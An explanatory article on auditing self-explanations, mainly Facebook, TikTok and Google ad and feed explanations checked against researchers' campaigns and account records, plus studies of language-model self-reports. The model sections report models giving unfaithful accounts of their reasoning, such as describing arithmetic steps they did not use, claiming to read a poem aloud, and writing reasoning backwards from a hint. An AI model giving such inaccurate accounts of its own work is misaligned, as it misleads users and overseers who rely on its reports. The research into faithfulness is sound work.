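# Auditing what systems say about themselves: ad explanations and language-model self-reports checked against ground truth

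## What self-explanations are and how they can be checked

A self-explanation is a statement by a computer system, or by the company running it, about why the system did something or how it tends to behave. Two kinds are now common. Social media platforms put a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button on advertisements, which opens an ad explanation that gives a reason the user was shown the ad. Chatbots built on language models give reasons for their answers when users ask.

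*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) includes a Facebook notice collected from a volunteer's browser. In it, Facebook explained an ad by saying that the computer maker Acer was looking for people interested in electronic music, which it judged from activity such as the pages they had liked and the ads they had clicked. Similarly, a language model might answer a medical exam question with "malaria" and add that it chose this answer because the patient had just come back from Ghana.

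The first check is whether each statement is true. Acer may never have selected that interest, and the model might have answered "malaria" wherever the patient had been. The second is whether the explanation leaves anything out. Acer may also have asked for people under thirty living in Germany, and the person typing the exam question may have added "I think it's malaria", which may have influenced the answer. The third is where the statement comes from. Medical texts so often link malaria to travel that the model might have written the sentence about Ghana whether or not the trip played any part in its choice.

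An explanation is correct if every cause it lists was a real cause, and complete if it lists every real cause. Andreou and colleagues define both properties formally for ads. An explanation is grounded if the state or process it describes produced it, so that its truth is not a coincidence. To judge any of these properties, an auditor needs ground truth, which is knowledge of the real causes that does not depend on the explanation.

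### The three steps behind an ad

Andreou and colleagues describe three steps by which Facebook shows a user an ad. First, Facebook infers the user's attributes, such as "motherhood" or "new mover", from likes, clicks and posts on its own pages, browsing elsewhere on the web, and offline sources such as loyalty cards and public records. At the time of the study, US advertisers could choose from more than 1,100 ready-made attributes, 45% of which came from data brokers, which compile and sell personal information.

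Next the advertiser selects an audience. The criteria, called targeting parameters, can be an age range, a place, some of the inferred labels, or an uploaded list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers. The advertiser also sets a price and a goal, such as showing the ad to as many people as possible. The platform handles the last step, ad delivery. When someone is eligible to see an ad, software runs an auction among all the campaigns competing for that person and picks the winner.

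The notice behind the button described the advertiser's selection. Facebook had a separate page for the attributes it had inferred and did not explain the auction. The researchers also set the auction aside, because its outcome depends on every rival advertiser and every available user. So even if the Acer notice is correct and complete about Acer's choices, it answers a narrower question than the one on the button. It explains why the user was in the permitted audience, but not why the platform's software then chose that user from that audience.

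Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since added information about ad delivery to the notice. Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, announced that the notice would summarize, by topic, how a user's activity "may inform" the machine-learning models that shape and deliver ads. By April 2025 the change had also reached Instagram's feed, Stories and Reels. "May inform" is a weak claim, because it would be true even of a topic that went into the models but made no difference to the ad in question. A stronger explanation is hard to provide, according to the Meta engineers Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023) in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising*, because the models make "nonintuitive connections" between activity and ads, the system chains several models together, and the explanation has to appear within a second or two.

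The delivery step may be taking over targeting that advertisers used to do. *Why Am I Still Seeing This?*, a study of Meta's ad controls and notices, found that most explanations for local ads did not mention location targeting, and suggests that a shift to targeting by AI may explain this. If so, some of those notices could list everything the advertiser selected and still omit why the user was shown the ad. A user cannot tell such a notice from one that leaves out location targeting the advertiser did select.

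### How a language model comes to explain itself

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), writes this as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer.

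The rules inside f come from training, and nobody writes them. Training on very large amounts of text adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, adjusts them again. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the resulting strategies as inscrutable even to the developers.

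The rest of the input is the prompt, which contains the user's question, any instructions from the company running the chatbot, and the conversation so far. Any part of it can change the answer, even parts the user would think irrelevant. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Because the model takes its own output back in as input, these steps can change what follows. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that putting worked steps into the prompt's examples raised accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 16% to 47%. Developers now also train models on such reasoning by having them attempt problems and rewarding results that a program finds correct. This reward favours reasoning that leads to right answers, but it does not test whether the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer.

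When the user asks "why?", the chatbot's software sends the model the earlier conversation with the new question at the end, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The model then generates the explanation as new text, the same way it generated its earlier answer, with no stored record of reasons to copy from. An ad platform does store the advertiser's parameters, so it could explain at least the audience-selection step by copying them into the notice.

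Anthropic researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it adds numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, and another determines its last digit. But when asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

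Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, report a more blatant example. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no means of doing. They attribute this to mimicry of human reports in the training data. They contrast it with a question about sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At a low temperature, an older Gemini model reported that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its replies. At a high temperature, the same prompt did not produce an accurate report. Still, the temperature can causally affect the report here, through the text it shapes.

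A model's explanation can carry information about its earlier internal states, beyond what the model could get by rereading its own words, but nothing guarantees that it does. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted known concepts into the internal activity of Claude models. The models could sometimes detect these concepts and sometimes make use of earlier internal states, though they usually failed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that explanations come from the same process as answers, without access to information about that process. Lindsey's results show that this is too strong as a general rule.

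Written reasoning is more likely to be part of the cause of an answer, since it comes before the answer, but it is not a record of the model's computation either. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal activity that matched the model's written steps. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

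### Three sources of ground truth

The most direct way for an auditor to know a cause is to create it. Andreou and colleagues bought ads aimed at volunteers who had installed their browser extension, then compared each ad's explanation with the targeting parameters they had selected. Only people who matched every required parameter could receive an ad, so each of those parameters was certainly part of the reason someone saw it.

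With language models, a planted cause can be a hint in the prompt or a preference instilled by training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters, for instance between washing machines, according to random weights on features such as noise and price. Because the weights were random, a model could not work them out by common sense. Planting a cause is less reliable here than in advertising, since a model can ignore a hint or learn a preference imperfectly. Atkinson and colleagues therefore compared the models' reports with weights estimated from the models' actual choices, rather than with the weights they had tried to instil.

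When auditors cannot set the cause themselves, they can often record a history. The extension in the Facebook study logged the ads that 35 people received and made a daily copy of the page listing their inferred attributes. Other auditors run test accounts, often automatically, so they know each account's full history. For a model that works with files and other software, auditors can use a log of its actions. These records are good for exposing false claims, such as a notice that attributes an ad to a video the account never played, or a model's report of a test it never ran. They are weaker evidence that an explanation left out a cause. A log may show that an account watched forty cooking videos, but it does not establish that the videos contributed to the account being shown an ad for a frying pan.

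The third source is an estimate made by changing the input. In the malaria example, the auditor deletes the trip to Ghana, asks again, and sees whether the answer changes. The auditor then judges the explanation by comparing the trip's influence (whether it changed the answer) with its mention (whether the explanation cites it). In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested whether a model was consistent with its own explanations, because they could not access the ground truth inside the model. Their results varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task, and they concluded that such explanations should not be trusted in general.

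Herrewijnen and colleagues think that most existing tests of this type are poorly suited to language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A change as small as a missing comma can also flip an answer, so when deleting words flips it, the content of those words may not be the reason. The usual remedies are to repeat each test many times and to compare deletions with harmless edits, which makes the experiment larger.

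A harder problem is that parts of a prompt do not contribute independently to the answer. If the exam question mentions both the trip and a blood test showing parasites, either may be enough for the model to answer "malaria". Deleting one would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. Models can also rely on what they learned in training. Some still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that carries sentiment. So an unchanged answer is weaker evidence against an explanation than it looks. A change that recurs over many runs, and that harmless edits do not produce, is much better evidence that the detail influenced the answer.

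### Plausible, accurate and grounded

Asking people whether an explanation convinces them would be far easier, but it measures plausibility, which Herrewijnen and colleagues define as how convincing an explanation appears or how well it fits human reasoning. Researchers usually score plausibility with human ratings, or by comparing the model's explanation with one that a person wrote. Neither method examines what caused the model's answer. A doctor will catch medical errors that a lay reader misses, but is still judging whether travel to Ghana is a good reason to suspect malaria, not whether it was the model's reason. In experiments that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, people often found explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

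*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also argues that the explanations a model gives on request are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the answer. In these papers, a faithful explanation is one that matches the real cause. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations could make them less faithful.

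User satisfaction has the same defect when used as evidence. In announcing Meta's new notice, Pavón said one aim was to help people "feel more secure" and invited them to report unclear or confusing explanations. Users can judge clarity, but they cannot see the advertiser's settings or the delivery models, so their approval is no evidence that the notice is correct.

An accurate self-report is not necessarily grounded. Lindsey points out that a model may truthfully call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such systems) only because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own workings. A grounded report changes along with the state it describes, so a memorized report can be identified by changing that state and seeing that the report stays the same, even though it is now false.

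People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its effect when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have wanted to avoid looking silly. But in several of their other experiments, outsiders who had only read a description predicted much the same influences that participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories of what is likely to cause what, and are right when the theory happens to fit. A reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking experiment concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is properly about the process of deciding. That may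 be a good defense of human introspection, but it is less useful for ad explanations, because someone who presses a button asking why an ad appeared wants to know the cause.

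## Facebook's ad explanations tested with researchers' own campaigns

Andreou and colleagues bought their own Facebook ad campaigns and found that Facebook's notices left out most of their targeting parameters and suggested a location they had never selected. These results describe the notices before 2018. In *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* (2019), Facebook announced more detailed notices, including the interests that matched a user with an ad.

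### Properties of an explanation

About 76% of the notices had two parts. The first stated a reason as fact, beginning "One reason you're seeing this ad is". The second began "There may be other reasons" and suggested further criteria, such as age and location. The researchers' own ads produced notices without the second part only when the researchers had selected no targeting criteria beyond age, gender and location.

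Whether a notice is incorrect or misleading depends on its wording. In a conference talk on the study, Andreou and colleagues imagined an advertiser who targets people interested in both koalas and kangaroos. A notice stating that the advertiser wants people interested in wallabies would be incorrect. If the notice gave koalas as the reason and added that the advertiser may also want people interested in wallabies, it would be misleading, because the stated reason is true but the suggested one is false. A notice is correct only if both the stated and suggested attributes are true.

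The paper defines the other properties using a more complicated audience:

A = (a1 AND a2) OR a3 OR NOT a4

Each letter stands for an attribute, such as an interest. A user can qualify by having both a1 and a2, by having a3, or by not having a4. Four users qualify in different ways:

| User | What Facebook knows | Complete personalized explanation |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | a1, a2, a991, a992 | a1, a2 |
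| U2 | a3, a993, a994 | a3 |
| U3 | not a4, a995 | not a4 |
| U4 | a1, a2, a996 | a1, a2 |

A personalized explanation depends on the recipient, as in the last column. Without personalization, all four users would get the same explanation, which would be complete only if it listed a1, a2, a3 and "not a4". Personalized explanations are consistent if users who match the same attributes get the same explanation, as U1 and U4 should. Explanations are deterministic if a user gets the same one every time they see an ad with the same targeting.

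In the example, "not a4" is something Facebook has recorded about U3. If a profile only had to lack a4, all four users would meet the "not a4" condition, and the complete explanations for U1, U2 and U4 would be longer.

The desirable properties depend on what the explanation is for. A user who only wants to know why an ad reached them may prefer a personalized explanation. Someone checking for discrimination needs to know about everyone the advertiser was trying to reach. The researchers also said in their talk that incomplete explanations are "not inherently bad", since a long list can overwhelm people. But a short explanation requires choosing what to include. If 90% of users have attribute a1 and 1% have a2, mentioning a2 is far more informative because it narrows a hundred users down to one, while a1 leaves ninety.

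### Getting the ads to the volunteers

Andreou and colleagues recruited their 35 volunteers from their coworkers and families. The browser extension recognized ads by features such as the "Sponsored" tag and saved each one with its explanation. Facebook usually stopped supplying explanations for a while after ten requests in an hour, so the extension queued its requests. Over five months it collected 26,173 different ads and their explanations.

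Other advertisers had bought nearly all of these ads, and the researchers could not see their settings, so they launched 135 campaigns of their own to get ground truth. The ads were bland, with stock photos and a suggestion to take a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. Each had unique text so that the researchers could match every notice to its campaign.

The main difficulty was reaching a few known volunteers among Facebook's billions of users. The researchers bid €25 per thousand showings, when Facebook typically suggested €7 to €8, and told Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible. They chose attributes that Facebook had already listed for the volunteers. Most volunteers lived in one city of about 150,000 people, so some campaigns targeted that city. Others used an uploaded list that combined the volunteers' contact details with public US voter records or French mobile numbers.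 The researchers added these other people because campaigns with an audience of fewer than 20 often failed.

Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and these produced 254 explanations from 14 people. The number and variety of campaigns matter more here than the number of people, because the researchers were studying how Facebook's software turned targeting parameters into notices rather than surveying users.

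### What the notices left out

Facebook personalized its explanations. In two campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had either of two interests. They had found one volunteer with only the first interest and another with only the second, and each volunteer received an explanation naming the interest they had.

To test completeness, the researchers ran 51 campaigns that required two attributes and 28 that required three. Every volunteer who received these ads had all the required attributes, but no notice gave more than one. In the larger collection of other advertisers' ads, the stated reason also included at most one attribute.

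Facebook's notices could omit details even about a single criterion. In three campaigns, the researchers selected one attribute supplied by the data broker Acxiom. The notices attributed the ad to "data provided by Acxiom" without naming the attribute, so a user could not tell whether it concerned income or home ownership. For ads targeted using an uploaded customer list, the notices did not show whether the advertiser had the person's email address or phone number.

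The researchers then tried to work out how Facebook chose the one attribute to show. The order in which they entered attributes made no difference in four campaigns. But in 23 campaigns that combined attributes of the same type, such as two interests, all 52 resulting notices showed the more common one. For example, Facebook showed "Video games", an interest of 915 million users, instead of "Photography", an interest of 659 million.

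When the researchers combined types of attribute in one campaign, demographic attributes took priority in the notice, followed by interests, then personal contact data, then behaviours. This order rests on 61 campaigns, spread unevenly across the combinations. In 36, the researchers combined contact data with one or two interests, and the notice always gave an interest. Only one campaign combined contact data with a demographic attribute and nothing else, and only four support placing contact data above behaviours. The order may well be right, since software tends to apply a fixed rule, but there is very little evidence for some of its steps.

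Advertisers could also exclude people with an attribute. The researchers did so in three campaigns, using an interest, a behaviour and a demographic attribute. Facebook never mentioned the exclusion in the notice and mentioned the uploaded list instead.

The researchers found no inconsistency between users. Of the 65 ads that reached more than one volunteer, 61 came with the same explanation for everyone, and the other four came with different explanations for recipients who had different attributes. But the explanations were not always deterministic. Of the 12,144 ads that the same person saw more than once, 3% came with different explanations. In over half of these cases, only the suggested criteria changed, usually because the notice gave a new location. This evidence is weaker than that from the completeness tests, because other advertisers bought these ads and may have changed their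 settings between viewings.

In the decisive test of whether the explanations were correct, the researchers ran 65 campaigns aimed at uploaded lists and selected no location. Every explanation still suggested that the advertiser wanted to reach people living in or near a particular place, such as Paris or Saarbrücken, which was always the recipient's current location. The researchers suspected that Facebook filled in this location automatically when an advertiser left the setting blank, and they did not think Facebook intended to mislead.

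Facebook told the news site Quartz that it was working to fix the location problem. It defended the word "may" by saying that its algorithm could add reasons beyond the advertiser's choices. That doesn't justify the wording in the notices, because the sentence there was about what the advertiser wanted, not about the algorithm.

### Hiding one criterion behind another

If Facebook shows the most common attribute, an advertiser can choose what the notice will contain. An advertiser targeting people with a sensitive attribute could add a second requirement that almost everyone meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to about 2 billion people. This would hardly change the audience, but the notice might then mention only the mobile device.

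*Facebook's transparency efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, an article in The Conversation by a member of the research team, describes one of the team's campaigns, which targeted people by email address and also required interests in "Photography" and "Facebook". Facebook's explanation mentioned only the interest in Facebook, which 1.3 billion people shared. Recipients would not have learned from it that the advertiser had their email address and had used it to target them.

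Hiding a contact list behind an interest is the disguise with the most evidence, because so many campaigns combined the two. The article's other example, that an advertiser seeking people with incomes below $20,000 could hide this by adding an interest in Facebook, is less certain. The 2018 paper classed financial attributes such as net worth as demographic, and its results suggest that a demographic attribute takes priority over an interest. A common demographic attribute might have worked better. The paper reports no campaign that combined a data-broker attribute with one of Facebook's own, so neither version has been tried.

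Advertisers did not need to disguise exclusions, because the notices did not mention them. ProPublica's *Facebook Doesn't Tell Users Everything It Really Knows About Them* (2016) recounts how its reporters had bought a Facebook ad in a housing category that excluded African-Americans, Hispanics and Asian-Americans. If Facebook treated that exclusion like the three in the researchers' campaigns, the people who received the ad could not have learned of it from the notice, and the people it excluded would not have received a notice.

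Facebook told Quartz that users in its own tests preferred a few reasons to a detailed list, and that it reviewed every ad before publication to catch malicious advertisers. That preference is a fair reason to give an incomplete explanation, but it does not justify choosing the least informative attribute. Ad review could reduce the harm, but it is a separate safeguard inside the company and does not change the notice users see.

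### The page of inferred attributes

Facebook's Ad Preferences page listed the attributes Facebook had inferred about a user and gave a reason for each inferred interest. Andreou and colleagues found between 4 and 893 attributes per person, with a median of 153, in the extension's daily copies of the page. On average, about 4% of a person's attributes changed each day, but the page showed only the current list.

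The researchers considered a reason precise enough if someone could use it to reproduce the inference. About 97% of the 9,929 reasons they collected failed this standard. Facebook typically attributed an interest to a page the user had liked or an ad they had clicked without identifying the page or ad, so a user who wanted to remove the cause would not know what to unlike.

The researchers checked whether the list was complete by comparing it with the volunteers' ad notices. They found 205 attributes, across 24 people, that appeared in a notice but never in the extension's copies of that person's Ad Preferences page. But 55 were profile details such as schools, languages and relationship status, most of which users could find elsewhere in their accounts. Others may have been on the page for less than a day, between two copies.

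The researchers therefore bought ads targeting attributes that were missing from a volunteer's page. They tried six data-broker attributes and four profile or language attributes, and succeeded with two of each. Facebook's terms allowed it to broaden an advertiser's criteria when it thought this would make a campaign more effective, so a volunteer might receive an ad without having the selected attribute. For this reason, the researchers counted a test as successful only if the volunteer received the ad and the notice gave the matching reason, which for a data-broker attribute meant naming the broker. This assumes that the reasons stated in the notices are true, which is reasonable here because the researchers had found omissions and false suggestions but no false stated reasons.

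None of the data-broker attributes appeared on any volunteer's page. ProPublica had already found something similar. Its reporters downloaded 29,000 categories that Facebook offered to advertisers, nearly 600 of which came from data brokers, and compared them with more than 52,000 attributes that readers had found in their own Facebook settings. None of the readers' attributes came from brokers. Facebook replied that the data was widely available, that it had not collected the data itself, and that the button on each ad showed when an advertiser had used such data. The researchers' Acxiom campaigns confirm the last claim, but also show that the button revealed little. Facebook later stopped offering the brokers' categories to advertisers, according to Quartz.

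The researchers found no errors in the reasons Facebook gave for inferring interests, but their test was small. They created a test account and liked 7 pages about US politics and 15 about television shows. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed each to a liked page, which was almost certainly correct because the account had no other activity. The test could have caught Facebook citing an ad click that never happened, but it could not show whether Facebook would pick the right cause for someone who had clicked ads, installed apps and liked hundreds of pages.

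### How much one example proves

Andreou and colleagues defended their small sample by arguing that one counterexample can disprove the claim that explanations always have some property, while no number of examples can prove it. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) had already applied similar reasoning to Google's Ad Settings page. It looked only for cases in which some browsing changed the ads a person received but had no effect on the page. It did not try to establish that the page was fully transparent, because a network could show ads about one interest after inferring a related one.

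The argument about completeness and correctness is sound. A notice that omits a required attribute refutes the claim that Facebook's notices are complete, however few people took part. The researchers could rely on this counterexample because they had set the parameters and checked that the recipients had every attribute. One false location might have been a rare fault, but 65 out of 65 indicates normal behaviour. One bad explanation from a language model would reveal even less about how often the problem occurs, because the model's answers can vary from run to run.

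The argument does not cover everything in the study. One pair of differing notices is enough to prove that personalization occurs. But consistency is a claim about all users who match the same attributes, so the researchers could say only that they had no evidence against it.

The rules for choosing an attribute are also general claims. The masking risk depends on them because an advertiser can rely on a disguise only if Facebook nearly always shows the common attribute. All 23 same-type campaigns followed this rule, but if they were a random sample of possible combinations, that result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with exceptions in up to 12% of combinations. The researchers wrote that their results suggested the rule but did not conclusively prove it. Even without proof, a dishonest advertiser could buy a few test ads to find out whether a particular disguise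 worked.

### Inferring the targeting from the recipients

By buying ads, researchers can see how a platform explains their own targeting, but not what targeting other advertisers, such as a lender or a political party, selected. In *Collaborative Ad Transparency*, Gkiouzepi, Andreou and colleagues (2023) tried to infer other advertisers' targeting from the people who received an ad, without using the platform's explanation.

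The researchers assumed that everyone who receives an ad matches its targeting. If all the volunteers who received an ad were interested in tattoos, that interest might be one of the targeting criteria, but so might anything else they had in common. Volunteers who did not receive the ad can help narrow the possibilities. If nearly every volunteer likes music but only a few received the ad, an interest in music alone is a poor explanation for who got it.

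The researchers considered 322 interests from Facebook's menu and assumed that the advertiser had required exactly two of them, which gives 51,681 possible pairs. The estimator then works as follows:

1. Find the interests shared by every volunteer who received the ad, and form all possible pairs from them. This rules out every other pair.
2. For each remaining pair, count the volunteers who have both interests. Call this number n, and call the number who received the ad r.
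3. Assume that everyone with both interests had the same probability p of receiving the ad, independently of everyone else. The probability of the observed pattern is then p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r).
4. Choose the pair that makes the observed pattern most probable, and break ties at random.

The value of p is the number of people the ad is expected to reach, divided by the number of Facebook users with both interests. An outsider cannot calculate p directly without knowing the advertiser's budget. One version of the estimator uses a fixed guess about the budget. Another uses expectation-maximization, a standard method that starts with a guess for p and repeatedly improves it from the data until the estimate stabilizes.

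In one test, the researchers targeted people interested in cats and tattoos. Of 248 active volunteers, 72 had both interests, and 17 of them received the ad. Those 17 had 42 interests in common, which left 861 possible pairs. If p is the share of matching volunteers who received the ad, it is 17 out of 72 for cats and tattoos. Another pair that matched all 17 recipients and 133 other volunteers would have a p of 17 out of 150. The observed pattern would be more than 800,000 times less probable under that pair than under cats and tattoos, because many more matching volunteers would have missed the ad. Both versions of the estimator correctly chose cats and tattoos.

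Gkiouzepi and colleagues tested the method with 420 Facebook users, whom they recruited mainly through articles in the Brazilian press around the 2018 presidential election. They ran 79 campaigns that reached at least one volunteer, and analysed the 45 that reached three or more. Each version of the estimator found the right pair in 17 of the 45, though not always the same 17.

Success depended heavily on how many volunteers received the ad. In 16 campaigns, the researchers targeted the city of Belo Horizonte. These campaigns typically reached only four volunteers, and the estimator was wrong every time. In the other 29, the researchers uploaded the volunteers' email addresses and typically reached 27 of them. All 17 successes came from these 29 campaigns. The estimator succeeded in 65% of the 26 campaigns that reached at least ten volunteers. In the other nine, the fixed-guess version still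 identified one of the two interests. For instance, it gave "Retail" and "Pop music" when the researchers had chosen "Retail" and "Photography".

These figures benefited from a correction that would be impossible in ordinary use. In 86 of 1,021 cases, a volunteer received an ad even though the extension had not recorded one of the targeted interests for them. The researchers thought that either the extension had missed these interests, since it copied the Ad Preferences page only every two days, or Facebook had not listed them. They added the missing interests by hand, which they could do only because they knew which interests they had targeted. According to the paper's campaign-by-campaign results, they did this in 11 of the fixed-guess version's 17 successes. Without the additions, step 1 would have ruled out the right pair each time.

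The researchers acknowledged that this made their results optimistic, but thought the effect was small because simulations gave similar results. The simulations are weak evidence for this because the simulated profiles had no gaps. The researchers also suggested a better remedy. They would assign a small probability of receiving the ad to people who seem not to match, so that one missing interest would count against the right pair without eliminating it.

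The researchers also used the simulations to estimate how many volunteers the method needs. They generated a million artificial users whose interests, alone and in pairs, were about as common as on Facebook. They simulated campaigns for 1,000 random pairs of interests, with different budgets and between 150 and 3,000 volunteers. When at least ten volunteers received the ad, the estimator was right more than 90% of the time, regardless of the total number of volunteers. A larger group helped mainly by making it more likely that ten of them would receive the ad. The researchers concluded that about 1,000 active volunteers would be enough for most campaigns, and that this would probably mean recruiting twice as many.

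The estimator was 65% accurate on the 26 Facebook campaigns that had reached at least ten volunteers, compared with 86% when the researchers simulated those campaigns. One reason was that the real volunteers had more interests than typical users, perhaps because they were more active online. Recipients in the real campaigns had 33 interests in common on average, compared with about four in the simulations, so there were far more pairs to choose from. When the researchers gave the artificial users interests like those of the volunteers, simulated accuracy fell to 74%. The remaining gap could have been due to chance or to Facebook favouring some matching users over others. The simulations could not test the second possibility because they, like the estimator, assumed that every matching user was equally likely to receive an ad.

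An auditor could compare an inferred pair with the notice for the same ad, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because the estimator is wrong about a third of the time even in the better cases. The method also takes volunteers' interests from the Ad Preferences page, so it misses any interests that the page omits. The researchers tested it only on pairs of menu interests. They expected it to work for longer combinations, but thought that rarer interests that advertisers type in would require many more volunteers.

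The weakest assumption may be that only matching users receive an ad. Gkiouzepi and colleagues thought it unlikely that a platform would deliberately go beyond what paying advertisers had asked for, but the terms quoted in the 2018 study allowed Facebook to do so. Meta has since gone further with Advantage+ audiences, a tool that uses AI to find suitable users from data such as past purchases and browsing. According to *Why Am I Still Seeing This?*, advertisers who use the tool do not have to provide detailed targeting criteria, so some ads may have no pair of interests to recover.

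## TikTok, Google and Twitter explanations tested against user records

Researchers who buy ads can check a platform's explanations against the settings they chose. Videos that a platform recommends on its own have no such settings, and outsiders cannot inspect the ranking software. But an auditor can create an account and record everything it does. If the platform attributes a recommendation to something the account never did, the auditor can tell that the explanation is false without knowing the real reason.

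### Comments that nobody wrote

TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) announced a "Why this video" button for the For You feed, the stream of videos that TikTok picks for each user. The company promised users "reasons why a particular video was recommended". These could include what they had watched, liked or shared, their comments and searches, the accounts they followed, and the video being recent or popular in their region.

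Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated test accounts to collect a large set of TikTok videos and their explanations. Some accounts only received videos, while others also liked or shared them or followed their creators. The researchers compared the explanations with each account's activity and each video's metadata.

TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. The reason was false every time, because there were no earlier comments for it to refer to. Someone who comments often could hardly ever disprove the same explanation, because "similar" is so vague.

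A rate of 34% is too high to be a rare fault, but it is not the error rate for TikTok's users in general, because many of them do comment and the sentence may sometimes be true for them. Even then, it may be true only by luck. To find out, an auditor could run pairs of accounts that differ only in whether they comment. If TikTok gave both accounts this reason equally often, the reason would not be grounded, even when it happened to be true.

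Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Such a reason may be correct, but it applies equally to everyone in the country, so it cannot explain why one user received the video and a neighbour did not.

The audit could not establish why TikTok gave false reasons. The company said it had tried to simplify the technical details by breaking them down into reasons like these. Perhaps its software uses one stock sentence for a whole group of signals and so reports some other kind of activity as "commented". That would explain the error, but the statement shown to the user would still be false.

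### Contradicted and compatible explanations

An explanation that contradicts a complete record of the account's actions is false, but one that fits the record may also be false. Suppose TikTok recommends a cooking video and cites the account's likes on thirty similar videos. The account did like those videos, but TikTok might have made the same recommendation without the likes, because the account had also watched all thirty to the end. The record can't show whether the likes affected the recommendation.

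The share of explanations contradicted by user records is therefore a minimum for the share that are false. It also depends on how active the account is. False claims about actions are easiest to catch on an account with almost no activity, because its record will contradict almost any such claim. As activity increases, more false explanations fit the record.

This test also cannot check explanations that do not cite a user's action. If Facebook's notice says an advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, the notice could be correct even if the test account has never played any music, because Facebook may have wrongly inferred the interest and then used it to select the ad.

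To confirm that something was a cause, an auditor has to change it and see whether the result changes.

### Random assignment on Google

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* used a tool called AdFisher to look for browsing that changed a user's ads but not their Google Ad Settings page. That page listed demographic details and interests that Google had inferred about the user, and let them edit the list.

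AdFisher simulated each user with a browser that started with no history or cookies. In one experiment, it ran ten simulated users at a time and randomly chose half of them to visit the top 100 websites about substance abuse, while the others waited. All ten then collected Google's text ads from the Times of India website. Because the ten ran in parallel on the same machine, differences in time or location could not explain a difference between the groups. The experiment used 100 of these batches, or 1,000 simulated users.

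The researchers used 90% of the data to train a classifier, a program that learned to predict from a user's ads whether that user had visited the substance-abuse sites. They did not decide in advance which ads it should look for. On the remaining users, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They then had to check that this was not chance. Many standard tests assume that each user's ads are independent of everyone else's, but these users were all drawing on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets. AdFisher used a permutation test, which does not need that assumption:

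1. Suppose that the browsing had no effect. The labels "visited" and "waited" would then be arbitrary.
2. Shuffle the labels at random within each batch of ten, and score the classifier's guesses against the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the classifier scores at least as well as it did with the real labels.

Ten users can be split into two equal groups in 252 ways, so ten batches allow 252^10 combinations, or about 10^24. AdFisher therefore estimated the p-value from a random sample of shuffles. After a correction for the number of experiments, the p-value was below 0.00005.

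Ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed made up about 16% of the ads shown to users who had visited the substance-abuse sites. The other group saw no Watershed ads. Yet the Ad Settings pages of all 500 visitors listed no interests. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, when they collected ads from the Guardian's website instead, and when every user began by visiting ten popular websites.

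Visits to websites about disability also changed the ads. Two ads headed "Mobility Lifter" and "Standing Wheelchairs" appeared 1,076 times to the visitors and never to the control group. This time Google added interests to the visitors' settings pages, but none was directly related to disability.

Random assignment shows that the visits affected the ads, but not how. Watershed's own site was among the 100 that the simulated users visited, so the centre may have paid to advertise to people who had visited its site, which is called remarketing. In that case, Google may never have inferred an interest in substance abuse. The page could then have listed every interest Google had inferred and still omitted something that determined the ads.

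Similar experiments with adult websites and websites about mental disorders or infertility found no significant difference in the ads. The researchers called these results inconclusive because their method can demonstrate an effect but not the absence of one. For example, Google might have stopped personalizing the ads after noticing that all the simulated users shared one internet address.

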